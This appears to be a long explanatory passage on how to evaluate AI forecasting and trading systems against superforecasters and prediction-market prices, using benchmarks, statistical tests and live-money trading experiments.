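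A tie doesn't rule out private information either. Suppose a bot has confidential facts about 2 of FutureEval's 99 shared questions, which let it assign the right answer a probability of 99% instead of 60%. It gains 50 points on each of the two, but its average rises by only about 1 point, far less than either 2026 test could detect.

Language models might plausibly have private information, such as knowledge of AI companies' unannounced research. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem (one of a famous set of math problems) that year. AI did solve one. A single miss is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that the AI forecasters knew about the labs' results in advance.

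A clear lead over the best people would be harder to interpret than a tie. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists quoted in Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post, predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because they think such people are already close to the limit set by chance. If they are right, better reasoning couldn't explain a large and lasting lead on these questions, and an evaluator should take private information much more seriously as an explanation. If they are wrong, AI systems may pull far ahead using only public facts. Alexander expects the answer to be clear within two years.

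### Ability that a plain test misses

The specialized systems in these tournaments, such as the AIA Forecaster, are mostly ordinary language models with scaffolding, software that directs a model's research and combines its answers. On ForecastBench in September, models without special tuning did slightly worse than ordinary people, while the best specialized systems matched superforecasters. An evaluator who tested only the plain models would have greatly underestimated what AI could do.

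Some of that difference may come from newer models rather than better scaffolding. The January standings allow a cleaner comparison, because Cassi's system used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which the institute had also tested. Cassi's system scored better than the institute's runs of either model. It searched the web for each sub-question, filtered the results, and had another model review the reasoning behind the forecasts. It also checked its forecasts against market prices, so not all of the gain came from better use of the models' own abilities.

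In FutureEval, Metaculus tests plain models by giving 65 bots the same prompt of about 30 lines, usually with a news search. The best of these bots came 2nd out of 96 entrants in the second quarter of 2025. The best one came 14th out of 134 that fall and 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. Both of those ranks are in about the top 10% of the field, so most of the relative decline had happened by fall 2025. The spring comparison also favors the outside teams because, unlike Metaculus's bots, they could switch models partway through the season. Nine of the ten best outside teams that answered a survey had used GPT-5.4, while the best plain bot used GPT-5.1.

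Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that good scaffolding helps about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models, though it can't bring a weak model up to the level of the best ones. In November, Alexander estimated that specialized systems were about six months ahead.

The amount of reasoning a model does can make a large difference to its score. Metaculus ran eight models twice with the same prompt, once normally and once with more computation for reasoning before they answered. All eight did better with more reasoning. If the comparisons were independent, that would happen by chance only once in 256 tries, but they weren't fully independent because all the bots answered the same questions. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points with more reasoning and 4.6 without.

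A developer could therefore test a model honestly, with a short prompt and normal settings, and still report much less ability than the model has, even if the model isn't holding back. Hobbyists built seven of the ten best bots in the spring tournament, so outsiders don't need a laboratory's resources to find the unreported ability.

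## Live comparisons with the market price

A forecaster can score about as well as a market by repeating its price, without knowing anything about the events. ForecastBench puts the market price in some of its prompts, and models that receive it do much better than models that don't. In an early results table, ForecastBench (2025) ranked superforecasters first, ordinary people second and language models below them. The top four model entries all received prices, yet their Brier scores on market questions (0.095 to 0.117) were worse than the ordinary people's (0.089).

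Copying the market price also hides any extra knowledge a model has about a few of the questions, because its overall score stays close to the market's. An evaluator therefore needs to measure how much information a forecaster's predictions add to the price.

### What a copied price is worth

ForecastBench runs its own baseline models twice on the same questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. In a forum analysis from August 2026, the pseudonymous writer Dominus compared 2,916 such pairs from 30 runs. The table gives typical results on the Brier Index (higher is better) and the implied Brier scores.

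| Forecast | Brier Index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Models without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| The shown price, copied exactly | 70.93 | 0.085 |
| The price on the day forecasts were due | 72.26 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 | 0.055 |

Without the market price, the models did little better than someone answering 50% every time. Seeing the price raised their scores by about 16 points, with improvements in 29 of the 30 runs. On average, they would have scored higher still by submitting the price unchanged. Of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard, 204 scored no better than a forecaster who copied the shown price.

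Agreement with the price doesn't prove that a model copied it. Several anonymous entries in the top 30 had 41% to 67% of their forecasts within half a percentage point of the price. But about half of the market questions had prices within 5 points of 0% or 100%, and a competent forecaster would be close to the price on many of those without copying it. The superforecasters had the prices too, and one wrote that a market price of 36% seemed "about right".

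### 527 forecasters against the price

Dominus also tested whether any of the 527 ForecastBench entries with at least 50 resolved market questions had beaten the market. For each entry, Dominus redrew the questions at random 2,000 times to see how much the entry's average edge could vary by luck. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

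Dominus describes the comparator as the price shown to forecasters, but the edges come from ForecastBench's scoring rule, which uses the price on the day the forecasts were due. That price is ten days newer and more accurate, scoring 0.0767 against 0.0843 on the 3,175 questions where both are known. A forecaster that copied the shown price exactly would therefore have an edge of about −0.008. Some of the 442 may have lost to the newer price while doing at least as well as the one in their prompts. On the public leaderboard, 35 entries score between the two prices.

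Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220 (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median forecast beat it by 0.0173 (p = 0.017). Both edges would count as significant if Dominus had tested nobody else. But around 90 of the 527 entries were close enough to the market that their true edge could be zero. A forecaster with no edge has a 2.5% chance of getting a 95% interval entirely above zero, so 90 of them would produce 2.2 such results on average by luck alone.

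Dominus argues that these two deserve attention anyway, because other people had named them three weeks earlier. Searching the whole list allows 90 chances of finding a forecaster who was merely lucky, compared with one chance for a forecaster named in advance. This is a good argument for the superforecasters, because researchers picked them for their records in earlier tournaments, so the idea that they might beat a market predates ForecastBench.

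It is a weaker argument for Cassi's system. The Forecasting Research Institute named the system in the July parity announcement because it had just passed the superforecasters on market questions. Most of the outcomes behind that ranking probably also count in Dominus's test, so the system had already been selected for doing well on much of the same data. Among 90 forecasters with no edge and independent results, the best would have a p-value of 0.004 or lower about 30% of the time. A better test would use only questions that resolved after the July announcement.

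### Why a ranking by edge changes nothing

Ranking forecasters by their edge over the market instead of by their Brier score does not stop a benchmark from rewarding copiers, because the order stays the same. Each forecaster's edge is the market's score minus its own, and the market's score is the same for everyone. If the market scores 0.08 and three models score 0.09, 0.10 and 0.12 on the same questions, their edges are −0.01, −0.02 and −0.04.

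Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, confirmed this on 25 ForecastBench rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, finding that the two rankings were identical in every round. The rankings can differ if forecasters answer different questions, but only because some forecasters got questions on which the market did badly. The usual remedy is to adjust for each question's estimated difficulty. The market's score on a question is the same for every forecaster, so the adjustment removes it and the rankings agree again.

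In the July 2024 round, the market price scored 0.069, better than all 130 model setups. Of the top 15 setups by edge, 14 had the price in their prompts, including the best, a version of GPT-4o. Ranking the setups by edge would have mostly rewarded staying close to the price, though it would have looked like a measure of knowledge not reflected in the price.

Measuring the edge is still useful for checking whether a particular forecaster beats the market, which is how Dominus used it. But it can't show whether a forecaster who loses to the market has some information the market lacks.

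### Information beyond the price

Suppose 200 contracts all trade at 50 cents. A model gives half of them a 90% chance and the other half 10%. In the first group 60% of the events happen, and in the second group 40%. The model is overconfident, and its Brier score is 0.33, worse than the market's 0.25. But anyone who knew how overconfident it was could treat its 90% as 60% and its 10% as 40%, and would beat the market. A forecast's information beyond the price is how much it can improve predictions in this way.

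The evaluator first converts every probability p to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 for 50% and about 2.2 for 90%. The next step is to fit a formula that predicts the outcomes from the price alone:

log odds of the event = β₀ + β₁ × (log odds of the price)

The evaluator then fits a second formula that also includes the forecast:

log odds of the event = β₀ + β₁ × (log odds of the price) + β₂ × (log odds of the forecast)

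Each formula assigns a probability to the actual outcome of each question. The evaluator takes the natural logarithms of these probabilities, averages the logarithms over the questions for each formula, and subtracts the first formula's average from the second's. The difference is the information beyond the price, in nats.

In the example, the first formula gives every outcome 50%, for an average of ln 0.5 = −0.693. In the second formula, β₂ is about 0.18, which turns the model's 90% into 60%. This raises the average to 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 = −0.673, so the model's forecasts add 0.020 nats.

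A model adds nothing by copying the market price, because the first formula already contains it. It also gets no credit for moving every price further from 50% by a constant factor in log odds, because β₁ can do the same. That adjustment is the simplest correction of the bias that Le found in Kalshi's political prices.

The measure itself is biased upward, because adding an input to a fitted formula never worsens its fit to past data, even if the input is noise. With N questions, a worthless forecast seems to add 1/(2N) nats on average. That is 0.002 nats for 250 questions but 0.018 for 28, about as many as a typical superforecaster in the study answered. Vaticinus subtracts this amount from every result. Without the correction, newer models would look better than they are, because fewer of their questions have resolved.

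Vaticinus applied the measure to 370,972 forecasts by leading models that ForecastBench had selected, from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 series. These forecasts added an average of 0.0046 nats before the correction and 0.0012 after it. The 23 superforecasters in the July 2024 round added 0.091 nats, with a 95% interval of 0.060 to 0.124.

An improvement of 0.091 nats means that the probability given to the actual outcome rises by about 10% on a typical question, compared with about 0.1% for an improvement of 0.0012 nats. In the betting test, a bettor who already knew the right values of β₀, β₁ and β₂, and faced prices as good as the first formula's predictions, would need about 33 questions to turn $1 into $20 with the superforecasters' information and about 2,500 with the models' information.

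Newer models did no better than older ones. Those released by mid-2024 averaged 0.0014 nats and those released in 2026 averaged −0.0024. A forecast can't contain negative information, so the negative figure presumably reflects an imperfect correction or bad luck that affected the models together because they answered the same questions. In a matched comparison of 17 base models, all 17 became more accurate when given the price, typically by 0.033 in Brier score. But the information they added beyond the price stayed near zero, at 0.0008 nats when they weren't given the price and 0.0028 when they were.

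### How firm the human comparison is

The superforecasters' figure comes from one round with 56 market questions. When Vaticinus scored people and models on those same questions, the superforecasters led by 0.087 nats, but the 95% interval ran from 0.004 to 0.177, so the true gap could be much smaller. Vaticinus also reports that the superforecasters added about 75 times as much information as the models, but that ratio is very unstable because the models' figure is so close to zero.

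The price may also have been out of date. On the 56 questions, Vaticinus reports a Brier score of 0.131 for the market and 0.087 for the superforecasters' median, an edge of 0.044. Dominus uses 57 questions from the same round and reports 0.100 for the market, which reduces the superforecasters' edge to 0.017. One extra question can't lower the market's average that much, so the two analyses evidently use different prices. Vaticinus seems to use the price that forecasters were shown, and Dominus the price from ten days later. If so, the newer price removes about 60% of the superforecasters' edge. Some of their 0.091 nats may then come from news during those ten days, which many of the models couldn't look up.

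Vaticinus, which develops forecasting systems, also raises the possibility that the superforecasters were correcting known biases in the prices, which takes no special knowledge of the events. The fitted formulas correct the simplest biases but not more complicated ones, and one round has too few questions to distinguish bias correction from special knowledge.

The measure is also too noisy to single out an individual model. Vaticinus split each round's questions into random halves and ranked the models separately on each half. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.87 for Brier scores but only 0.09 for information beyond the price. An evaluator who suspects a particular model would need far more questions than a single round provides.

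Research agents, which search for information and use other tools, did slightly better than plain models. Those that outside teams submitted to ForecastBench averaged 0.0040 nats over 13 rounds. Vaticinus suggests that research may matter more than model size, but only as a hypothesis, because the average falls to about zero without the best round. Several of these agents search the live web, so they could also have found a newer market price. Averaging the market price with the forecasts of the AIA Forecaster, another system that does its own research, improved on the market price alone, but that result comes from a backtest.

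### Prophet Arena

Prophet Arena is a live test that uses contracts on Kalshi. Every model receives the same recent news and the latest prices, so differences in score don't depend on which model searches better. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 1,367 events that ended before October 11, 2025, about 76% of them in sports. GPT-5 scored 0.184 and the market scored 0.187, each with a margin of error of 0.006. The four other models highlighted in the paper scored between 0.189 and 0.219.

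GPT-5's lead could easily be luck, and better calibration could also explain it. Yang and colleagues grouped forecasts by probability and compared the forecasts in each group with how often the events happened. The average gap was 6.9 percentage points for the market and 4.2 for GPT-5. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so poor calibration added at least roughly 0.069², or 0.005, to the market's average squared error. Someone who knew how to correct the prices for this could have beaten GPT-5 without reading any news.

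Most of the models' accuracy seems to have come from the prices. On a sample of 100 events, models given only market data did slightly worse on average than models also given the news, and their results varied more. Their forecasts mostly followed the market but were more cautious, often giving a lower probability when the market price implied that an outcome was almost certain.

Some models beat the market when the event was still far off, but the market was the most accurate in the final hours. Traders can bet on a game while watching it, which is one reason Yang and colleagues left forecasts from the last three hours out of their main results. They attribute the models' early lead to broad background knowledge. Early prices may also be less accurate because some traders don't want to tie up their money for months.

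### The 2026 World Cup

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) compared four AI assistants with betting odds. The assistants (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok) had web search and forecast all 104 matches about a day before kickoff, giving the chances of a win, a draw and a loss after 90 minutes. The researchers converted the odds to probabilities by removing the bookmaker's margin, which averaged about 5%. On Brier's original scale from 0 to 2, the market scored 0.4688 and the assistants scored 0.4705 to 0.4828.

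The assistants' probabilities for the first-listed team correlated with the market's at 0.97 to 0.99. All four favored the same result in 92% of matches. In each of the other eight matches, one assistant disagreed with the other three and the odds were close to even, so a small difference in probability was enough to change the pick. Inside information, such as news of an injury, would more likely have produced a large disagreement, possibly in a match with a clear favorite.

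Claude mentioned the odds in all of its explanations and Gemini in only 12%, yet Gemini's forecasts also stayed close to the market. Gemini's explanations don't show whether it used the odds without mentioning them or reached similar numbers from the teams' form and strength.

In the knockout stage, three of the four assistants scored slightly better than the market (0.425 to 0.429 against 0.431). Ding and colleagues write that the market led in both stages, but their figures contradict this. The knockout odds were opening lines, the first odds that a bookmaker publishes, so the assistants may have had newer information. The sample of 32 matches is also far too small for such a slight lead to be meaningful.

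### Market questions without market prices

A study can use prediction-market questions without testing whether a model beats the market. Li, Li and Cong compared models with a constant forecast, equal to the share of questions that resolved "yes", in their September 2026 backtest on 3,000 settled Polymarket contracts. On events from mid-2025 onward, the constant forecast scored 0.216, and four versions of Claude beat it by 0.024 to 0.033. Of two older open-weight Qwen models, the larger did about as well as the constant forecast and the smaller did worse.

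The Claude models could therefore to some extent tell likely events from unlikely ones without searching. But traders may have been much better at this. Li, Li and Cong list the lack of a comparison with Polymarket's prices as one of the study's limitations.

### The Federal Reserve test

In July 2026 the Financial Times compared forecasts of US interest-rate decisions by an AI system, the market and superforecasters. According to Good Judgment, this was a backtest that began with the November 2024 decision and used controls to keep later information from the AI system. The Federal Reserve normally makes eight rate decisions a year, so the backtest can't have covered many more than a dozen.

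The AI system was about as accurate as the market, and its own explanations suggest this was because it relied on market prices. For the April 2026 meeting, it reported that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, its starting points included Polymarket and CME FedWatch, a tool that derives probabilities from futures prices. A system that starts from market prices and seldom moves far from them will score about the same as the market, so the tie is weak evidence that it could forecast rates independently.

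Superforecasters seem to have done better on these decisions. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* cites a Financial Times finding that they were 30% more accurate than futures prices in 2024–2025. But that period included only about 16 decisions, and some of them were hardly in doubt.

### Where edges appear

Market prices are generally a hard benchmark to beat. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, describes a study of about a million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. Events with a forecast of p% happened about p% of the time, although there were systematic errors in some important subject areas. A forecaster could still beat well-calibrated prices by being better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

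A forecaster can improve most on market prices near 50%. Someone who knows the outcome beats a calibrated price b by an average of b(1 − b) in Brier score, which is 0.25 when the price is 50% but less than 0.05 when it is 5%. On ForecastBench, Dominus found that the average entry did best relative to the market where the market was least certain. Its Brier score relative to the market was 0.035 better in the least certain group of prices than in the most certain group. Among the 90 entries that roughly kept up with the market, the difference was 0.013.

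*Forecasting Future Language* (2026) found a similar pattern in mention markets, where people bet on whether someone will say a particular word. Asking models to start from the market price and evaluate it improved their calibration, particularly when the price was mid-range. Combining the model's forecast with the price helped further. A test for hidden knowledge could therefore concentrate on mid-range prices, although luck also has its largest effect there.

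There is less direct evidence about thin markets. Vaticinus describes the markets in its study as liquid and leaves open whether models add more in thinner ones. "Liquid" is a loose description, since the set includes Manifold, which uses play money, and Metaculus, where people submit forecasts instead of trading. Prices should be easier to beat where few people trade, but beating them is also weaker evidence of hidden or superhuman knowledge.

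People can beat a well-known market without inside information. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared superforecasters with Polymarket on 16 races, using forecasts and prices from the day before the election. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket scored 0.101 (lower is better), assuming that the Democrat won in Alaska, where counting was unfinished. About four-fifths of that lead came from Iowa, Ohio, Michigan and Kansas. In all four states, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a better chance than Polymarket's prices implied, and the Democrat won. The lead may therefore reflect a single correct judgment that Democrats would do better than the market expected.

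In Kansas, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a 52% chance of winning about a week before the election, when Polymarket's price was 38%. By the day before the election, the price had risen to 53%. If an AI system had made the same forecast, an evaluator might have suspected that it had seen a private poll, but the superforecasters had no known access to one.

An edge over a market price is easiest to get when the price is out of date. On ForecastBench, a system could improve on the shown price by 0.0076 just by looking up the current one. With enough questions, this edge would pass any of the statistical tests, and it would count as information beyond the shown price because the newer price improves predictions. But traders already had that information, so only an edge over the price at the moment of the forecast can be evidence of hidden knowledge.

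Using a later price causes the opposite error. Douven points out that a market's closing price includes news up to the close, so comparing it with an earlier forecast is unfair to the model and could hide a real edge. Even a price taken at the time of the forecast may lag behind the news, especially in a thin market. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the times of the model's successes with those of public announcements. If the edge appears mainly in the first hour after an announcement, the model is probably reacting to the news faster than traders.

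## Trading with real money

Trading profit looks harder to fake than any other sign of forecasting ability. A trader has to pay the current price, so nobody can make money just by beating an outdated one. Live trades are also made before the outcome is known, so it can't leak into the forecast. And each dollar of profit comes from someone who had a reason to get the price right.

Profit is also a noisy sign of what a model knows. It depends on how much the trader stakes on each forecast, what the trades cost and how much risk the trader takes. A trader can also profit without forecasting, for example by offering to buy a contract at 48 cents and sell it at 52, which earns the difference whenever both offers find takers. And a developer with ten accounts can show only the most profitable one.

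### How accuracy turns into profit

In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) worked out how a forecaster should bet to profit from accurate forecasts. Kagan works at Kalshi Research. Kalshi is an exchange that charges fees on trades, so it stands to gain if people think AI trading is profitable.

For a yes/no contract, let p be the forecast, q the price and r the true probability. The forecaster buys 2(p − q) contracts, or bets on "no" if that number is negative. Each contract costs q and pays r on average, so the expected profit before costs is 2(p − q)(r − q). This can be split into parts:

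2(p − q)(r − q) = (r − q)² − (r − p)² + (p − q)²

To check this, write r − p as (r − q) − (p − q). Its square is (r − q)² − 2(p − q)(r − q) + (p − q)², and substituting this into the right-hand side leaves 2(p − q)(r − q).

The difference (r − q)² − (r − p)² is the forecaster's average edge in Brier score. The other term, (p − q)², is the squared disagreement with the price, which is never negative. A forecaster who is more accurate than the price therefore makes money on average if trading costs don't exceed the squared disagreement. Those costs include fees, the gap between buying and selling prices, and the rise in price as the forecaster buys. Gu and colleagues also prove that essentially no other way of betting guarantees a profit to every forecaster with a better Brier score.

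An accurate forecaster who bets differently can lose. One of their examples has three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Forecast | Price | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 10% | 5% |
| B | 39% | 89% | 10% |
| C | 0% | 1% | 85% |

The forecast is very inaccurate, but the price is even less accurate, with squared errors that add up to 1.33 compared with the forecast's 1.12. If the forecaster bets only on the largest disagreement, it pays 10 cents for contracts on A that are worth 5 cents on average. If it instead bet in proportion to all three disagreements, it would earn 72 cents on average, mostly by betting against B. In another of the examples, a forecaster that uses the stakes from testing by betting also loses money, 28% on average, even though it is more accurate than the market.

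A forecaster who is less accurate than the market price can also profit. Suppose the price is 50%, the forecast is 90% and the true probability is 60%. The forecast's squared error is 0.09 and the price's is 0.01, but the forecaster pays 50 cents for contracts worth 60 cents. By the formula, the expected profit is 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.08.

A forecaster trading a single yes/no contract makes money on average whenever its forecast and the true probability are on the same side of the price. Profit therefore shows that the forecaster tends to be right about whether the price is too high or too low, which is weaker than showing that its forecasts are more accurate than the price.

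Gu and colleagues simulated this strategy on 94,453 forecasts from 18 combinations of model and prompt. They used recorded buying and selling prices and assumed the trades wouldn't move those prices. The table gives some of the results as percentages of the money spent, using the more profitable prompt where they list more than one.

| Model | From accuracy | From disagreement | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
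| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | −65.0 | +64.8 | −0.2 |

GPT-5.5 made a 16.8% return even though its forecasts were less accurate than the market's, so anyone judging its accuracy by the return alone would have been wrong.

Five of the 18 combinations were significantly more accurate than the price, by 0.003 to 0.008. Luck alone would produce an average of about 0.5 such combinations. None of the 527 entries that Dominus tested on ForecastBench did significantly better than the price, so these results may be a sign that the newest models have begun to beat market prices. But the five combinations answered overlapping questions, and two of them used the same Gemini model with different prompts.

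### A $200 account on Kalshi

Gu and colleagues also gave Gemini 3 Pro $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. Every two hours the model forecast a batch of contracts, and software adjusted its holdings based on how its latest forecasts differed from market prices. The model made 1,605 forecasts, traded in 129 markets and paid $26.31 in fees. The account ended at $360.67, a gain of 80%. Without the three best and three worst trades the gain was 24%, so those six trades produced most of the profit.

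Gu and colleagues report an annualized Sharpe ratio of 3.35 for the account, with a 90% interval of 0.90 to 6.12, which looks much too narrow. A ratio of 3.35 over 26 days corresponds to a t-statistic of 3.35 × √(26/365), or about 0.9. If daily returns were roughly independent, the interval should run from about −3 to 9.5, and a trader with no edge would do at least this well nearly a fifth of the time. Gu and colleagues were testing whether the strategy could survive real fees and thin markets, and they don't claim to have shown a reliable profit.

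They also excluded a market about which AI model would be ranked first at the end of April, because its rules didn't specify which ranking to use. They list this exclusion separately from their general ones, which they describe as fixed in advance. In a $200 account, dropping a single losing market afterward could noticeably change the result.

In a live trade from late March, the model profited from careful reading that an evaluator could easily mistake for inside information. The contract was on whether the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve would hold more than 415 million barrels on April 1. The government had announced an emergency release of oil, so "yes" cost only 12 cents. The model noticed that the official report gives the reserve's level as of 7 a.m. on Fridays, and that the government had awarded the first contracts for the oil only that Friday. It bought 81 "yes" contracts. The next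 day the report showed the reserve unchanged at 415.44 million barrels, and the model sold at 87 cents for a gain of $60.75.

### Six models that lost money

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models, of the same generation as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days, from January 12 to March 9, 2026. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of their money.

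Starting February 9, the same models also traded on Polymarket, where they lost only 1.1% on average. That figure covers half as much time and includes a model that never made a trade. Even so, the models did worse on Kalshi, where the average account lost about 12% of its remaining value between mid-February and March 9.

The Kalshi losses are weak evidence about forecasting in general, because 71% to 97% of each model's settled positions were bets on the weather. The models were competing with traders who could consult professional weather forecasts.

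Trading costs can also hide a real edge. Zhang and colleagues note that the gap between buying and selling prices was often 2 to 5 cents. Suppose traders will buy a contract at 48 cents and sell it at 52, and a model correctly values it at 52. The model is more accurate than the midpoint of 50, but it cannot trade at a profit. The models also sold more than half of their positions before the outcome, so they paid the gap a second time.

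In March, Zhang and colleagues added four newer models, but only for three days and with simulated money. GPT-5.4 gained 1.2% on Kalshi from five trades, far too few to draw a conclusion from. They planned a longer run, but no results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The losses may well be out of date, since later models did much better in Gu and colleagues' simulation.

A model's returns can depend more on how it bets than on what it forecasts. In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed one agent's archived Polymarket forecasts under different betting rules. Staking $10 on each of 58 contracts lost 10.7%. Staking in proportion to the gap between the agent's forecast and the market price lost 55.5%. The agent's own rules, which skipped 16 of the trades and limited the risk on the others, gained 15.9%. With so few trades, that gain could easily be luck.

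The 55.5% loss is consistent with Gu and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees a profit only to forecasters who beat the market price. These forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than answering 50% every time, so those furthest from the price may have been the most wrong. Wang and colleagues also used a different betting rule. They made the dollars spent proportional to the gap between forecast and price, while Gu and colleagues make the number of contracts proportional to it. A dollar buys 20 contracts at 5 cents but only 2 at 50 cents, so Wang and colleagues' rule bet far more heavily on long shots.

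### From $35 to $2 million

In July 2026, Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the founder of Preseen, a company whose bots compete in Metaculus tournaments, had told him the company's AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believed the founder, but the post contains no account records.

The money would have grown by a factor of about 57,000. By Ville's inequality, if prices were fair and the founder added no deposits, the chance of such growth was at most 1 in 57,000, no matter how the system bet. Fees would only make it less likely.

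That limit applies to one bettor chosen in advance, so the number of people who tried also matters. *Tarek Mansour*, a profile of Kalshi's co-founder, says the exchange had roughly two million monthly users in May 2026. If all of them had started with $35 and bet everything on reaching $2 million, as many as 35 could have succeeded by luck. But few people bet like that, and if 1,000 people tried it with AI systems, the chance that any would succeed by luck is under 2%.

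Smaller profits are much less informative. More than half of Polymarket accounts lost money on the 2026 US midterms, according to CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*, but many ordinary traders could still have made a profit.

If the founder's account is accurate, luck is a poor explanation. Preseen's results elsewhere also point to skill. Its bot placed third in the spring Metaculus Cup and beat every human in Market Pulse, a Metaculus tournament on finance.

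The markets were probably thin, though. A bettor who correctly forecasts 60% when the price is 50% could in principle multiply its money by 57,000 in about 540 bets by staking a fifth of its account each time. Near the end, it would have to put almost $400,000 on a single contract, but Alexander estimates that a trader can usually put in only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. At $3,000 per contract and an average return of 20%, making $2 million takes about 3,300 contracts, or 110 a week. A person could hardly research that many, but Alexander says AI systems can bet on hundreds of markets a week.

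The system could therefore have made the money by finding thousands of small pricing mistakes that nobody else had bothered to correct. Some of the contracts may have been on events that were effectively over. This would be impressively diligent, but it doesn't require private information or better judgment than a good human forecaster's.

### Language models trading shares

The market for large companies' shares is harder to beat than a thinly traded prediction market, because so many professionals study those companies. Profits from shares are also harder to interpret, since most shares rise when the whole market does. Researchers therefore look for alpha, the return that remains after subtracting what the portfolio would have earned from its exposure to the market and to known investment styles, such as buying growth stocks.

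Two tests, *StockBench* (2025) and *When Agents Trade* (2025), found that language models could trade profitably. FutureSearch (2026) and Jia, Yu and colleagues, in *Inside the Trading Loop* (2026), also reported beating the market. A larger test by Jackson Wang, *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), found no sign of skill.

| Test | Length | Result | Comparison | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
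| *StockBench* | 4 months | several models above 2% | 0.4% for holding the shares | largest fall 11–14% for the best models, against 15.2% |
| *When Agents Trade* | 2 months | one agent beat holding Tesla shares | holding the same asset | Sharpe ratio 6.47 |
| FutureSearch | about 9 months | 21% alpha a year | S&P 500 | Sharpe ratio 3.1 |
| Jia and colleagues | 5½ months | 34.5% | 14.4% for an S&P 500 fund | largest fall 26.8%, against 6.3% |
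| Wang (2026 period) | 10 months | −0.6% to 8.1%, by model | 12.1% for an S&P 500 fund | no significant alpha |

Luck could easily explain the 2025 results. In Wang's test, two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, more than the typical lead in *StockBench*. The Sharpe ratio of 6.47 over two months has a t-statistic of about 2.6. That would be significant for an agent chosen in advance, but this result was a highlight from a test of several agents on several assets.

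FutureSearch's founder had told Alexander that the company was beating the stock market by 25%. Its published record is for a paper portfolio, so it risked no money and paid no trading costs. The company forecast every stock in the S&P 500 on August 5, 2025, then simulated buying those it rated most undervalued and betting against the most overvalued. The portfolio's Sharpe ratio of 3.1 over nine months gives a t-statistic of about 2.7. Setting aside that the company chose what to publish, this is the best evidence of skill among these tests.

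Jia and colleagues' account shows why an evaluator needs to know what made the trades. They designed a system in which language models analyze the news, but throughout the recorded period the account ran on fixed backup rules that used no language model. Under these rules, it bought shares that had recently risen. The account returned more than the market but took much more risk, and its Sharpe ratio was lower than the market's.

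Wang ran six models 91 times over a rising market (2026), a falling one (2022) and a crash with a rebound (2020). Their mean alpha across all runs was −2.3% a year (95% interval: −4.7% to 0.1%). The models lost less than the market in 2022 only because they kept over half of their money in cash. In 2020 they had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak and 14% at its lowest point, so they missed much of the recovery. Trading a random company from the same sector each time would have worked about as well.

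Wang also removed the headlines or swapped them between companies to test whether the models gained anything from the news. Neither change significantly affected returns, although the models often cited the news as their reason for a trade.

The timing of the news mattered far more. A simple rule that traded on earnings headlines seemed to make 0.32% per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by date. Many of those headlines had come out after the market closed, so the rule was trading on news that hadn't been published yet. With the correct times, it lost 0.07% per trade.

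These results don't rule out skill in stronger systems. Wang used small and mid-size models with a simple prompt. A single run's alpha also had a standard error of about 7.2% a year, so the true alpha would have to be about 20% a year for one run to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

### How an edge fades

Alexander asked Preseen's founder whether the system could repeat its success over the next seven months. The founder said no, because it had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and people with similar AIs were starting to compete for the rest. Each profitable trade pushes the price toward the trader's forecast, which leaves less profit for the next trade.

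Competitors may even run the same model. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes a cryptocurrency market in which 3,505 agents, all running on Qwen3-235B, traded their users' real money for three weeks in early 2026. The users gave their agents different instructions, but prices in such a market must partly reflect how that one model interprets the news.

This changes what an edge over the market measures. Suppose human traders give each of many events a 30% chance, while a model correctly gives 50%. If the price is the average belief weighted by wealth, the model's edge depends on how much of the money its own copies control:

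| Money controlled by copies | Price | Model's edge | Questions needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0.04 | 196 |
| Half | 40% | 0.01 | 785 |
| 90% | 48% | 0.0004 | almost 20,000 |

The model has the same advantage over the human traders in every row, but in the last row it is nearly impossible to detect by comparing the model with the price. To measure it, an evaluator would need forecasts from people who couldn't see the market or consult AI systems.

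If the copies are wrong, the price will contain their mistake. A forecaster who doesn't share it can then beat the market without being especially good.

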